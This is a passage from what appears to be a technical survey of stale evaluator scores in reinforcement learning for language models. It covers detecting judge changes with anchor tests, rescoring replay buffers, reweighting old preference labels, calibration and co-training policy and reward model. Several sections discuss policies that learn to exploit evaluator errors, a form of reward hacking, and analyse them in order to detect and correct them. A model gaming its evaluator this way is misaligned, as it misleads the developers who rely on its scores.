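With 200 anchors, the test raised an alarm in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs, after a median of 498 items. Li's comparison with other detectors puts detection at 97%, but it appears to leave out alarms raised before the judge changed, so two of the 60 were probably early false alarms. The rule never attributed the change of judge to the product, but this was a weak test of attribution because the quality monitor reacts only to falling scores, and the new judge's scores were higher on average.

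A stricter prompt for the same model was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could trigger the quality alarm. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more. With a window of 50, it correctly attributed only 91 of the HelpSteer2 runs. Widening the window didn't increase false alarms, but it delays any conclusion that the product is at fault.

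In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. Under the rule, "judge" is still the correct verdict in those runs, because a changed judge can no longer measure the product reliably. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out that the product, or the policy in the case of training, has also become worse. The developer still has to assess it again with a judge whose accuracy is known.

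The anchor test also has to be fast enough. In another experiment, an artificial change lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors, one every 20 items, and a window of 50, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors, one every five items, it made no such errors on that dataset. A more sensitive quality monitor makes these errors more likely because it reacts sooner to the judge's false scores.

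### Why a rolling test raises so many false alarms

A common way to monitor a judge is a rolling z-test. After each new anchor score, it compares the latest average gap with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. That level applies to a single test, and with 27 independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%. These tests are not independent, because successive windows overlap, but each stream contained about 240 anchor scores, with a test after each new one.

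Li found that, on streams in which nothing changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 runs and 67% of TL;DR runs, compared with 3% for the betting test. The Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, had a false-alarm rate of 8% on HelpSteer2 after calibration on 60 unchanged streams. However, it detected the new judge version no more often than that, also in 8% of runs.

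In training, the number of anchor scores matters more than their share of all scores. One anchor for every five items increases judge calls by 20% in a run that already scores every rollout. But with 1,024 rollouts per batch, one anchor for every 20 still gives 51 anchor scores per step. Detecting the change of 0.15 in the noise-free example would then take just over one step.

An alarm comes some time after the change, so the buffer already contains scores from the new version under the old version's label. Storing the time of each anchor score helps the developer estimate when the change happened. The developer can then rescore everything from shortly before that point onward and calculate a new baseline.

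### Changes that fixed anchors miss

The betting test monitors averages, so it can miss a change in how the judge ranks responses. On HelpSteer2, the new Gemini version changed the average correctness score by only −0.008, yet it gave 30% of the items a different score. Some of these differences may be noise, but an alarm based on the average would hardly detect them even if all were real. For training, the developer should also compare how the old and new judges rank the anchors, as in Zhang and Yang's 200-call audit. The test also has less power to detect a change confined to one topic, such as code, because it pools anchors from every topic.

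No analysis of fixed anchors can reveal evaluator staleness. The anchor test and the developer's actual concern are different averages of the same error, where J is the judge's score and A is the anchor set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \in A}\,[J(y) - h(y)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[J(y) - h(y)]$$

The policy π appears only in the second, so if J stays fixed, the first cannot change, even when the policy's responses do. Li uses this property to prove that a worse product cannot trigger the anchor test more often than its false-alarm rate. It also means that the test cannot detect staleness. In the earlier example of the step-by-step opening, anchors from the start of training would have kept showing a false-positive rate of 8% while the actual rate rose to 32%.

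Detecting staleness therefore requires trusted labels on current outputs. They needn't cover every output, because the judge can score a large sample and people can correct it using a small random part. Li's quality monitor works on this principle, with a cheap judge for every item and an expensive one for the corrections. With N judged outputs and n labelled ones, the estimated quality is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h(y_j) - J(y_j)\big)$$

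The second term estimates the judge's average error on current outputs, with the sign reversed. If it averages −0.10 over 200 labels and individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, its standard error is about 0.02, so the judge is clearly scoring too high on average. The judge's ability to rank responses needs a separate check. With 200 freshly labelled pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is about three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70% but not to 77%.

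Overall averages can hide a problem in one part of the data. When Li slightly lowered quality on one criterion and one topic, separate tests for each topic detected the change, but a monitor that pooled the topics never did, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of items. Averages can also hide the errors of a judge that has become inaccurate only on proofs or long answers.

High-scoring responses should also get extra labels, since the policy learns most readily from responses the evaluator overrates. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the distribution of a trained reward model's scores with that of a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. The measured difference rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, even though later reward models were better on average. Labels on individual responses are still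 necessary, because two evaluators with identical score distributions could rank the responses in opposite orders.

If the judge's error grows on current outputs but not on the anchors, the judge may be stale, or people may have changed their standards. Having people relabel some of the anchors shows which explanation is right. If the new scores match the old ones, standards have not changed in general, but if they differ, the anchors' labels are out of date.

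### Rescoring stored responses

Rescoring the stored data is the most direct repair when the evaluator's version changes. *PEBBLE*, the preference-based method for simulated robots, requires rescoring because every round of human feedback changes the reward model. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe this relabelling as integral to PEBBLE.

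Their experiments show how quickly versions of the reward model can accumulate. In one test, people gave 48 preferences about a pole-balancing task in batches of eight, so the reward model went through about six rounds of feedback. The first version had learned from only eight comparisons, so without relabelling, the earliest experience would have kept the least reliable scores.

Relabelling takes little computation in that setting. The reward model had four hidden layers of 128 units, with about 50,000 weights between them, while a language-model judge may have billions. At Li's estimate of $0.00156 per call to the stronger judge, rescoring a buffer of 50,000 responses costs $78. That estimate assumes 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens per call, so long reasoning responses would cost far more. But a judge that gives only a short verdict usually uses less computation to read a long response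 than a policy of similar size uses to write one.

The developer can make fewer judge calls by rescoring a record only when the trainer draws it. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 rollouts from each of the last ten steps, and the trainer draws 500 of them per step. After a change of judge, old records make up all of the draws in the first step, 90% in the second, and so on, for a total of 2,750. Rescoring on demand therefore needs at most 2,750 calls instead of 10,000. This saving depends on drawing whole groups. If the trainer draws single rollouts but needs the mean score of each group of eight, it may have to rescore eight responses for every one it uses. Priorities based on old scores also remain wrong until the trainer draws the record.

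Some scores may not need replacing. Muslimani and Taylor added 50,000 actions from a random policy to the training data and gave them all the lowest possible reward. Most of these labels were slightly too low. The method improved learning significantly in 23 of 36 comparisons and never made it significantly worse. By the same reasoning, a response that every reasonable judge would reject, such as an empty answer, can keep its low score after a change of judge.

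Rescoring with an unchanged judge does not repair staleness, as the previous section explained. Rescoring with a new judge can do harm if that judge is accurate on current outputs but not on older ones. The risk is greater when the judge's latest training data no longer contains responses like those in the buffer. Before rescoring, developers should test the new judge on labelled samples of both current and older outputs. If it fails on the older ones, they can discard those records or keep the old scores for groups that a single earlier version scored in full. Keeping the old scores at least avoids comparing scores from different versions within a group.

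### Retraining on current outputs

Updating a stale reward model requires data on the responses it now has to score. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect this data in each round. The current policy generates new pairs of responses, annotators choose the better response in each pair, and a reward model trained on these choices guides the next round of policy training.

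Wolf and colleagues studied four such rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions for chatbots. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most experiments used reward models with 70 million. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, using the 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of human annotators. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

Repeating the process made the reward model substantially more robust. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the methods that restarted from the original policy kept the gold score above zero even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed, though most methods improved little after the third round and no method closed the gap.

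Training each new reward model on the preference pairs from every round gave higher gold scores than using only the latest pairs, especially at moderate divergence. Sampling from all the rounds while keeping the training set at its original size did only slightly better than using the latest pairs, so much of the benefit seems to come from the amount of data rather than from mixing old and new responses.

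Keeping all the old pairs also requires more training. If each round adds 1,000 pairs and the reward model is trained for one pass over all the data so far, four rounds process 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total. Training only on the latest pairs would process 4,000. Both approaches need the same number of new labels, so discarding old pairs saves very little when annotation is the main expense.

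Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective than keeping all the data. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights gave no clear improvement over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one improved results much more and came close to keeping all the data. The larger size also helped when the developers trained only one reward model per round, so a reward model that is too small may limit how well every other choice works.

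Results also depended on which weights the policy started from in each round. Restarting from the original supervised model was the most reliable option. Continuing from the previous round's policy could make earlier damage permanent. The average gold score of policies trained this way did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the policies' responses. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A better reward model cannot always repair a policy that has already learned from a bad one, so developers have to check for staleness before the damage becomes severe.

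Restarting from an earlier policy can leave a large gap between μ and π when training uses a replay buffer. The stored rollouts then come from policies further along in training than the current one, so they may be very unlikely under it.

New labels have to come from a reliable source. Chen and Pan's image judge gained less and less from repeated training on its own labels. A language-model method called RLP-SPG also makes its own labels, by generating ten responses to a prompt and preferring one from the largest group with the same meaning. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that it did worse than ordinary PPO on summarisation with both models they tried. Its summaries beat the reference summaries in 57.1% of comparisons with one model and 72.8% with the other, while PPO's did so in 62.9%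 and 80.5%. The researchers used their own implementation of RLP-SPG because they could not find a public one.

### Reweighting old preference labels

When new labels are too expensive, Ackermann and colleagues propose retraining the reward model on the old ones, with more weight on pairs that resemble the current policy's responses. They treat staleness as a distribution mismatch, because the reward model learned from responses by μ but now scores responses by π.

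This mismatch matters even with unlimited data if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. It then has to choose where to be accurate, and training makes it accurate on the pairs that are most common. Suppose a reward model can judge responses only by length, and its reward changes in proportion to it. People like medium responses best, then long ones, then short ones. The old policy wrote 50% short, 40% medium and 10% long responses, while the current one writes 10% short, 40% medium and 50% long. Leaving out pairs of equal length, the data look like this:

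| Pair | Preferred | Share under μ | Weight | Share under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | medium | 69% | 0.2 | 14% |
| Short and long | long | 17% | 1 | 17% |
| Medium and long | medium | 14% | 5 | 69% |

Trained on the old pairs, the reward model learns that longer responses are better. This rule is right for 86% of pairs from the old policy but only 31% of pairs from the current one. The reward model has not changed and every human label is still correct, but the reward model now pushes the policy toward worse responses. Training with the weights in the table gives the opposite rule, that shorter responses are better, which is right for 69% of the current policy's pairs.

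The weight w is the one that corrects stored pairs for DPO, but here it changes the evaluator instead of the policy. It is still correct when the pairs carry labels. The probability of a labelled pair is that of the prompt, times that of each response, times that of the annotator's choice. Dividing this probability under π by the one under μ cancels the prompt and the choice, which leaves only the responses' probabilities. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the trainer multiplies each pair's loss by w and gets the average loss that pairs from π would give:

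$$L^{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[-w\,\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

R_θ is the reward model, and σ turns the difference between its scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The annotators' choice cancels out of the weights only if they would still make the same decision. A reward model's training data, like a replay buffer, can therefore contain both outdated responses and outdated labels, and the weights correct only for the outdated responses. If a company has changed its rules on what a chatbot may say since the labels were collected, reweighting makes the reward model apply the old rules more accurately to current responses.

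Exact weights also need a lot of data. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra loss caused by having finitely many pairs. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the part that depends directly on sample size shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. A maximum weight of 5 therefore requires 25 times as many pairs as a maximum weight of 1 to keep that part at the same level. For long responses, the largest weights can be extremely large, for the reasons given earlier.

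### What the reweighting experiments support

The full method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), works in stages. In each one, the trainer updates the policy using 100,000 generated responses, reweights the original preference pairs and retrains the reward model on them. The trainer also resets PPO's critic, which had learned to predict the old scores. The KL penalty keeps the policy near where it was at the end of the previous stage, rather than near its original starting point as usual.

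On summarisation and chatbot tasks, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The win rates (%) against reference responses were:

| Task and model | Standard training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
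| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Standard training means GRPO for the largest model and PPO for the others. The gains on summaries are large. They also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three stages of OCRM. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. The method needed no new labels, but in one comparison it took 19% longer (653 minutes instead of 549).

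It is much less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues limited each ratio to at most 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001 to control the variance of the weights. The largest possible weight was therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Even a pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely under the current policy kept a weight of about 0.9. With weights this close to 1, the reward model in the length example would still prefer longer responses.

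An ablation with one seed also suggests that other parts of the method produce much of the gain. PPO reached 59.6%, and three stages of OCRM reached 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model but moving the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. In a separate test of two-stage training, exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

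The researchers did not test a reward model retrained on the same pairs without weights. Retraining alone could explain part of the remaining gain, even without correcting for the distribution, because a new model may make different mistakes from the ones the policy had learned to exploit. The clearest evidence for the weights comes from a small two-dimensional problem, where the researchers used them in full. Standard training stalled, while retraining with weights brought the policy close to the best solution in three stages.

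The two studies also had different results when training continued from the previous policy. Ackermann and colleagues always continued from it, and performance rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.9% after five. Wolf and colleagues found it the least reliable choice. One possible reason is the KL penalty, whose usual coefficient was 0.05 in the first study and 0.0001 in the second, though differences in reward scale make these numbers hard to compare. Another is that about 278,000 preference pairs were available from the start in the first study, while 1,000 were collected per round in the second. Keeping the policy close to well-labelled data may prevent the damage that made continuing risky.

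Both sets of results are limited because they rely on simulated annotators. A gold model applies the same standard every time, but people disagree, make mistakes and change their minds. This shortcut is common; Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies outside language modelling and found that fewer than half had tested their methods with people other than the researchers.

Reweighting therefore works best when the reward model's labels are still valid, its training pairs include enough responses like the current policy's, and μ is known. If the policy has developed a new kind of response, the developer needs new labels.

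Both studies generated fresh rollouts for policy training, so neither had to deal with old scores in a replay buffer. Repairing the reward model with new labels or new weights creates a new evaluator version, so a trainer that uses a buffer has to rescore the stored responses before comparing them with fresh ones.

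## Correcting both errors when the model and its evaluator change together

A run that retrains its reward model while the policy is still learning can face three problems at once. Some stored responses come from older checkpoints, some stored scores come from older evaluators, and the newest evaluator may be inaccurate on the newest responses. No single correction removes all three:

| Correction | Off-policy bias | Evaluator version change | Evaluator staleness | What it needs |
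|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | removed by exact weights, reduced by token-level or truncated ones | no effect on the scores | no effect in the policy's loss, reduced in the reward model's loss | stored log-probabilities |
| Clipping | limits the damage | no effect | no effect | stored log-probabilities |
| Age limits | reduced | ends only when the old records expire | no effect | the policy version or collection step of each record |
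| Rescoring | no effect | removed | no effect | stored text and evaluator calls |
| Score calibration | no effect | corrects a shift in level, but not most changes in ranking | reduced if the labels cover current outputs | trusted labels, usually from people |
| Evaluator retraining | no effect | creates a new version | reduced | human labels on current outputs, or reweighted old labels |
| Fresh rollouts scored by a current evaluator | removed | removed | remains if the evaluator is inaccurate on current outputs | new generation and evaluator calls |

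Applying importance weights to the reward model's loss, as Ackermann and colleagues do, can reduce staleness. The denominator is then the probability under the model that generated the preference pairs, often the model from before reinforcement learning, rather than under the checkpoint that generated the rollout. A run can therefore have fresh rollouts but a reward model trained on pairs that are thousands of updates old.

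Weights in the policy's loss don't change the stored responses' scores. *RePO* (2025), a method that adds stored responses to GRPO, gives a response less influence once it has become unlikely under the current policy, so that old responses don't reverse the policy's progress. But a response that is still likely keeps its influence even if its score is outdated. One of the method's retrieval rules also selects the stored responses with the highest rewards. If an earlier judge scored some responses too highly, this rule would favour them.

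### Two version numbers for every record

An age limit counted in updates measures how far the policy has moved, but it doesn't register a change of judge, because replacing a judge requires no updates. *HarnessX* (2026), a system for developing agents, uses a first-in, first-out buffer whose capacity limits the age of its records.

Suppose such a buffer holds 1,000 trajectories and gains 100 per round, and the developers replace the judge just after round 500. In round 501, the stored trajectories are between one and ten rounds old, so they all pass the age limit, but they still carry the old judge's scores. Without rescoring, some of those scores stay in use until round 510. Even an age limit of one round would have admitted the newest of these trajectories in round 501.

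A record can be used as is only if its policy version is recent enough and its evaluator version matches the current one. If the policy version is too old, the record may still be usable with importance weights, but if the evaluator version doesn't match, the record needs a new score. The evaluator version should cover everything that can change a score, including the judge's weights, prompt, rubric and sampling settings, the answer parser and any calibration curve.

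For agents, the records also need to include the version of the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). In *HarnessX*, the harness changes during training along with the weights. When a trajectory enters the buffer, the system runs it once through the checkpoint that generated it and saves the log-probabilities to disk. These log-probabilities are for the exact text that the old harness assembled, so the trainer must compute the current policy's probabilities on the same text.

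A new evaluator affects saved checkpoints as well as the buffer. A checkpoint that the developers saved as the best so far may be the best only by the old evaluator's scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting a reward could trigger a new check of the affected checkpoints and trajectories before training continues.

### The order of work

When both the policy and the evaluator have changed, the trainer should work in this order:

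1. Check the current evaluator against trusted labels.
2. Rescore the stored responses.
3. Recompute each group's mean and advantages.
4. Apply the importance weights and clip.

The new evaluator should be checked before it rescores the buffer, because rescoring spreads any fault in it through all the stored data. The check should test the quantities that the update will use. Zhang and colleagues describe a system, AgentOmnia, that compares a candidate reward model with reference judgements in three ways: how consistently it ranks responses within a group, how often it gives an advantage the wrong sign, and whether the sizes of the advantages agree. A reward model can do well on overall measures and still fail these tests.

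Rescoring can also fail for technical reasons. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a valid negative verdict from a verification attempt that failed because of a software or network problem. If a call times out, the trainer should retry it or leave the record out, because storing a zero would mark the answer as wrong even though the check never finished.

Clipping must use the new advantages because it depends on their signs. In the earlier group of four responses, a new judge changed the first response's advantage from +1.34 to −0.45. Suppose one of that response's tokens has a ratio of 1.3. PPO would clip the token under the old advantage, because its probability has already risen by more than 20%. With the new advantage, PPO keeps the token and lowers its probability with a weight of 1.3 × 0.45, or about 0.59. A trainer that decided what to clip before rescoring would discard this correction.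 Methods that remove only tokens or responses with negative advantages also depend on the sign.

The ratios don't depend on the scores, so the trainer can compute them at any point, and computing them early lets it use them to weight the baseline. In the two-response example, the plain average of the new scores in the buffer is 0.60, while their importance-weighted average is 0.75, the current policy's true mean. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the average gradient when the weights are exact, but it does when they are truncated. The correct gradient is −0.125, and truncating the weights at 2 gives −0.075 without a baseline, −0.105 with the plain average and −0.1125 with the weighted average.

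### Combining a cheap score with a trusted one

Trusted scores may be too expensive to collect for every response. Let m be a cheap score, such as a small judge's, and r a trusted one, such as a careful human rating. Suppose the developers can generate fresh responses and score them cheaply, but have trusted scores only for stored responses. They want the current policy's average trusted score, E_π[r]. Writing r as m + (r − m) and applying importance weights to the second part gives

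$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[m] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-m] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[m] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,(r-m)]$$

The first term on the right uses the fresh responses, and the second uses the stored ones to correct the cheap score's errors. Statisticians call the resulting estimate doubly robust because it can be right for two different reasons. If the trainer uses approximate weights ŵ instead of the exact w, its bias is

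$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\hat w - w)(r-m)\big]$$

This is zero if either the weights are exact or the score m equals each response's average trusted score, even if the other is badly wrong. The first case requires μ to give some probability to every response π can produce. Both cases assume that the developers fixed m without using the trusted scores that now correct it, and that r is worth trusting. If r comes from a stale evaluator, the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity.

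The old evaluator from the two-response example can serve as the cheap score and the new one as the trusted score. The current policy's average old score is 0.5, and the weighted correction is

$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times (0.5-1) + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times (1-0) = +0.25$$

which gives the true value of 0.75. Without weights the estimate would be 0.30. A better cheap score makes the weights matter less. With scores of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, the estimate without weights would be 0.69.

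The cheap score also reduces noise. Suppose the squared weight averages 147, as in the earlier 1,000-token case, and is unrelated to the scores. With 1,000 stored responses and trusted scores whose square averages 0.3, ordinary importance weighting has a standard error of about 0.21. If the cheap score is typically wrong by 0.1, the correction term has a standard error of about 0.04. Trusted scores on 1,000 fresh responses would reduce the correction term's standard error to 0.003.

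Poor overlap between the policies can still make the estimate badly wrong, because the stored responses may include none of a kind that the current policy has learned to write. Suppose the current policy writes this kind half the time, the old policy wrote it once in 1,000 responses, and the cheap judge overrates only this kind, by 0.2. The correction should be −0.1. With 200 stored responses, there is an 82% chance that none is of this kind, which would make the correction zero. A single example would make it −0.5.

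Multiplying both terms by ∇log π gives a gradient instead of an average score. In the two-response example, the terms are +0.25 and −0.375, which add up to the correct −0.125. Zhang and colleagues apply a related idea to training in WMRL, where a research agent receives simulated rewards and a small stream of real executions corrects their bias. This resembles collecting trusted scores on some current outputs, where the weights would be 1.

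### What Causal Judge Evaluation measured

The fullest test of calibration and reweighting together evaluated models rather than training them. Causal Judge Evaluation, by Landesberg and Narayan, compared five sources of responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as μ. The other four sources were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, provided the trusted scores.

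Calibration converts the judge's score into a predicted trusted score. The simpler version fits a curve that never decreases and preserves the average trusted score. The recommended version first combines the judge's score with the response's length, since judges often favour long answers, so it can change how two responses to the same prompt are ranked.

The researchers also stabilised the importance weights by replacing each with a smoother value that depends on the judge's score. They tested many sample sizes and shares of trusted labels, with these average results:

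| Data and method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Stored responses, calibrated scores, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Stored responses, calibrated scores, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, calibrated scores, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
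| Doubly robust, calibrated with length, stabilised weights | 94.1% | 0.026 |

Calibrating fresh responses worked well, reweighting stored ones failed, and combining the two methods gave no advantage over calibrating fresh responses alone. With trusted labels on only 5% of responses, calibration ranked 99% of pairs of policies correctly, at about one fourteenth of the cost of labelling every response. Random guessing would rank 50% correctly. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad policy, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

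Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size for the policy with the changed prompt from 0.6% to 95%, but the rankings remained close to random. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100% and the estimate would describe the old policy. Weights close to 1 probably also explain the small typical error in the fourth row. The error figures leave out the bad policy, and the other four were of similar quality, so an estimator could give them all nearly the same value and still have a small error.

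Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to poor overlap. They prove that the standard error of a reweighted estimate from n responses is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here α and β are the shares of π's and μ's responses that fall in a region, σ is the lowest noise in the trusted score there, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within it. The researchers chose a region containing 90% of the target policy's typical responses. It contained 80% of the stored responses when the target was the same model with another seed, but only 19–49% for the other policies. They recommend at least 70% before relying on stored data.

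They report that poor overlap multiplied standard errors by 24 to 61 for those policies. But with shares of 19–49%, α/√β is only 1.3 to 2.1. If the reported factors are the product in the formula, most of the increase came from differences within the region, and the 70% rule is an incomplete check.

The log-probabilities were also unreliable. For the same model with another seed, every weight should be exactly 1, but the effective sample size of the raw weights was 26%. The researchers computed the log-probabilities by running finished responses through the models again, and they suspect that differences in tokenisation and in the providers' software caused the errors. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effects of poor overlap from those of bad weights. A trainer that records its own log-probabilities and uses stored data only a few updates old may do much better.

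Calibration did not correct the scores in every case. The researchers tested whether the calibrated scores had an average error of zero for each policy, a check they suggest running with 50 to 200 trusted labels. Three policies passed, but the scores for the bad one were 0.31 too high. In a coding test, GPT-4o mini's scores for its own answers also failed the check, with an average error of 0.065. A separate experiment on preference pairs varied the share of positive labels in the calibration data while the true share stayed at about 51%. The estimates were 0.14 too low with 30% positive labels and 0.14 too high with 70%. Similarly, a curve fitted to an early checkpoint's mostly poor responses could produce scores that are too low for a better policy later.

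These results support calibrating a judge on fresh labels and checking it again for each new policy. They don't show that a calibrated judge trains a better policy. The study compared the average quality of fixed policies, and a judge that is right on average can still misdirect an update. The trusted scores also came from a language model, not from people.

### Updating the policy and its evaluator together

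Some systems alternate between training the language model and training its evaluator, which avoids long gaps between evaluator updates. They differ mainly in what they do with old data and who supplies the new labels.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, use changes in the policy to create labels for the reward model. The reward model first ranks responses from the current policy, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The old and new policies then answer another set of prompts, and the reward model learns to score the new policy's answers higher than the old policy's. The updated reward model ranks new responses in the next round, so the policy doesn't train on scores from the earlier version.

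In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had two rounds of training, with one reward-model update between them. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first round and 54.1% after the second. Repeated DPO training reached 43.4% after two rounds and 47.2% after three. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, the policy rose from 20.6% to 38.4%.

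Part of this advantage came before the reward model was updated. After the first round, the policy already led repeated DPO by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.7 points after the second. Its responses also grew 12% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 24% longer on Arena-Hard in the second round. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so a preference it shared with the reward model could have inflated the scores.

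The weak point is the assumption that newer answers are better. Suppose the reward model overrates the step-by-step opening from the earlier example, and the policy's use of it rises from 10% to 90%. If the two answers in each pair are independent, only the new one has the opening in 81% of pairs, and only the old one has it in 1%. Training on these pairs with the new answer marked as better would make the reward model overrate the opening even more.

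Shi and colleagues use two safeguards. They keep the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and they remove pairs in which the new answer scores much lower than the old one. Both rely on the existing reward model's scores, so neither can reliably detect a mistake that the policy has learned from that model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model at every step. Their method, SAVE, samples a group of fresh responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the reward model's estimate of the average score for that prompt. It trains the reward model to move high-scoring responses further above this average and low-scoring ones further below it. The updated reward model then rescores the same group, and the trainer recomputes the advantages before updating the policy. This follows the order described above, except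 that SAVE doesn't first check the evaluator against outside labels. SAVE keeps no replay buffer, so old scores can't accumulate.

The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%, and 33.9% on a newer version of Arena-Hard, up from 30.2%. The reward model's own scores can therefore contain useful training information, though the gains are modest.

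A reward model's own labels can't show which of its confident judgements are wrong. If it scores a bad response well above average, training on that label raises the score further. SAVE filters out responses that score close to the average, but this removes uncertain judgements and keeps confident errors. The filter also loosens during training until it admits every response. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, improving the policy also exposes weaknesses in the reward model, but exposing a weakness doesn't supply the correct label. Chen and Pan's image judge, which also trained on its own labels, gained less from each successive update.

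New labels from outside the two models offer better protection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and up to 200,000 preference labels:

- Offline training collects all the pairs from the initial policy, trains the reward model on them and then trains the policy.
- Periodic training collects pairs from the latest policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. It then retrains both models from their starting weights, using all the pairs so far for the reward model.
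- Online training collects 64 labels at a time. It updates the reward model on that batch, then uses the new scores to update the policy. Old pairs influence later updates only through the weights they have already changed.

The best method trains online and chooses informative pairs to label. Its reward model includes 100 small networks that estimate uncertainty, and the method selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across these networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training with 200,000. The researchers project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at one million labels, but that figure extrapolates fitted curves well beyond the data.

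Frequent updates made earlier online methods deteriorate sharply after an initial improvement. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly encourages both responses in a pair. The tenfold saving therefore comes from the whole method, including this change and the choice of pairs, not just from a fresher reward model.

The feedback came from a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The simulator is much larger than the policy and stayed fixed, so it could correct the small reward model on current outputs. But it also measured the final win rates, so if the policy had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, neither the labels nor the win rates would have shown it. A developer using this approach would also need people to judge a separate sample of current outputs that isn't used to train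 the reward model.

### Varying policy age and evaluator version separately

No published experiment seems to vary the age of rollouts and the version of their evaluator independently. Wolf and colleagues' study of repeated feedback rounds comes closest, since it varied the reward model and the policy's starting weights separately. But it used only fresh rollouts, so it gives no evidence on how a new evaluator affects old rollouts.

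A direct test could take rollouts of several ages, such as 0, 64 and 256 updates, score each set with both an old and a new evaluator, and train a policy on every combination. People would have to judge the results, because either evaluator would be biased toward policies trained on its scores. The test needs every combination because the errors interact. In the two-response example, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. It is not known whether the combined damage in a real run is smaller or larger than the sum, and the answer determines how much a developer gains by fixing only one error.
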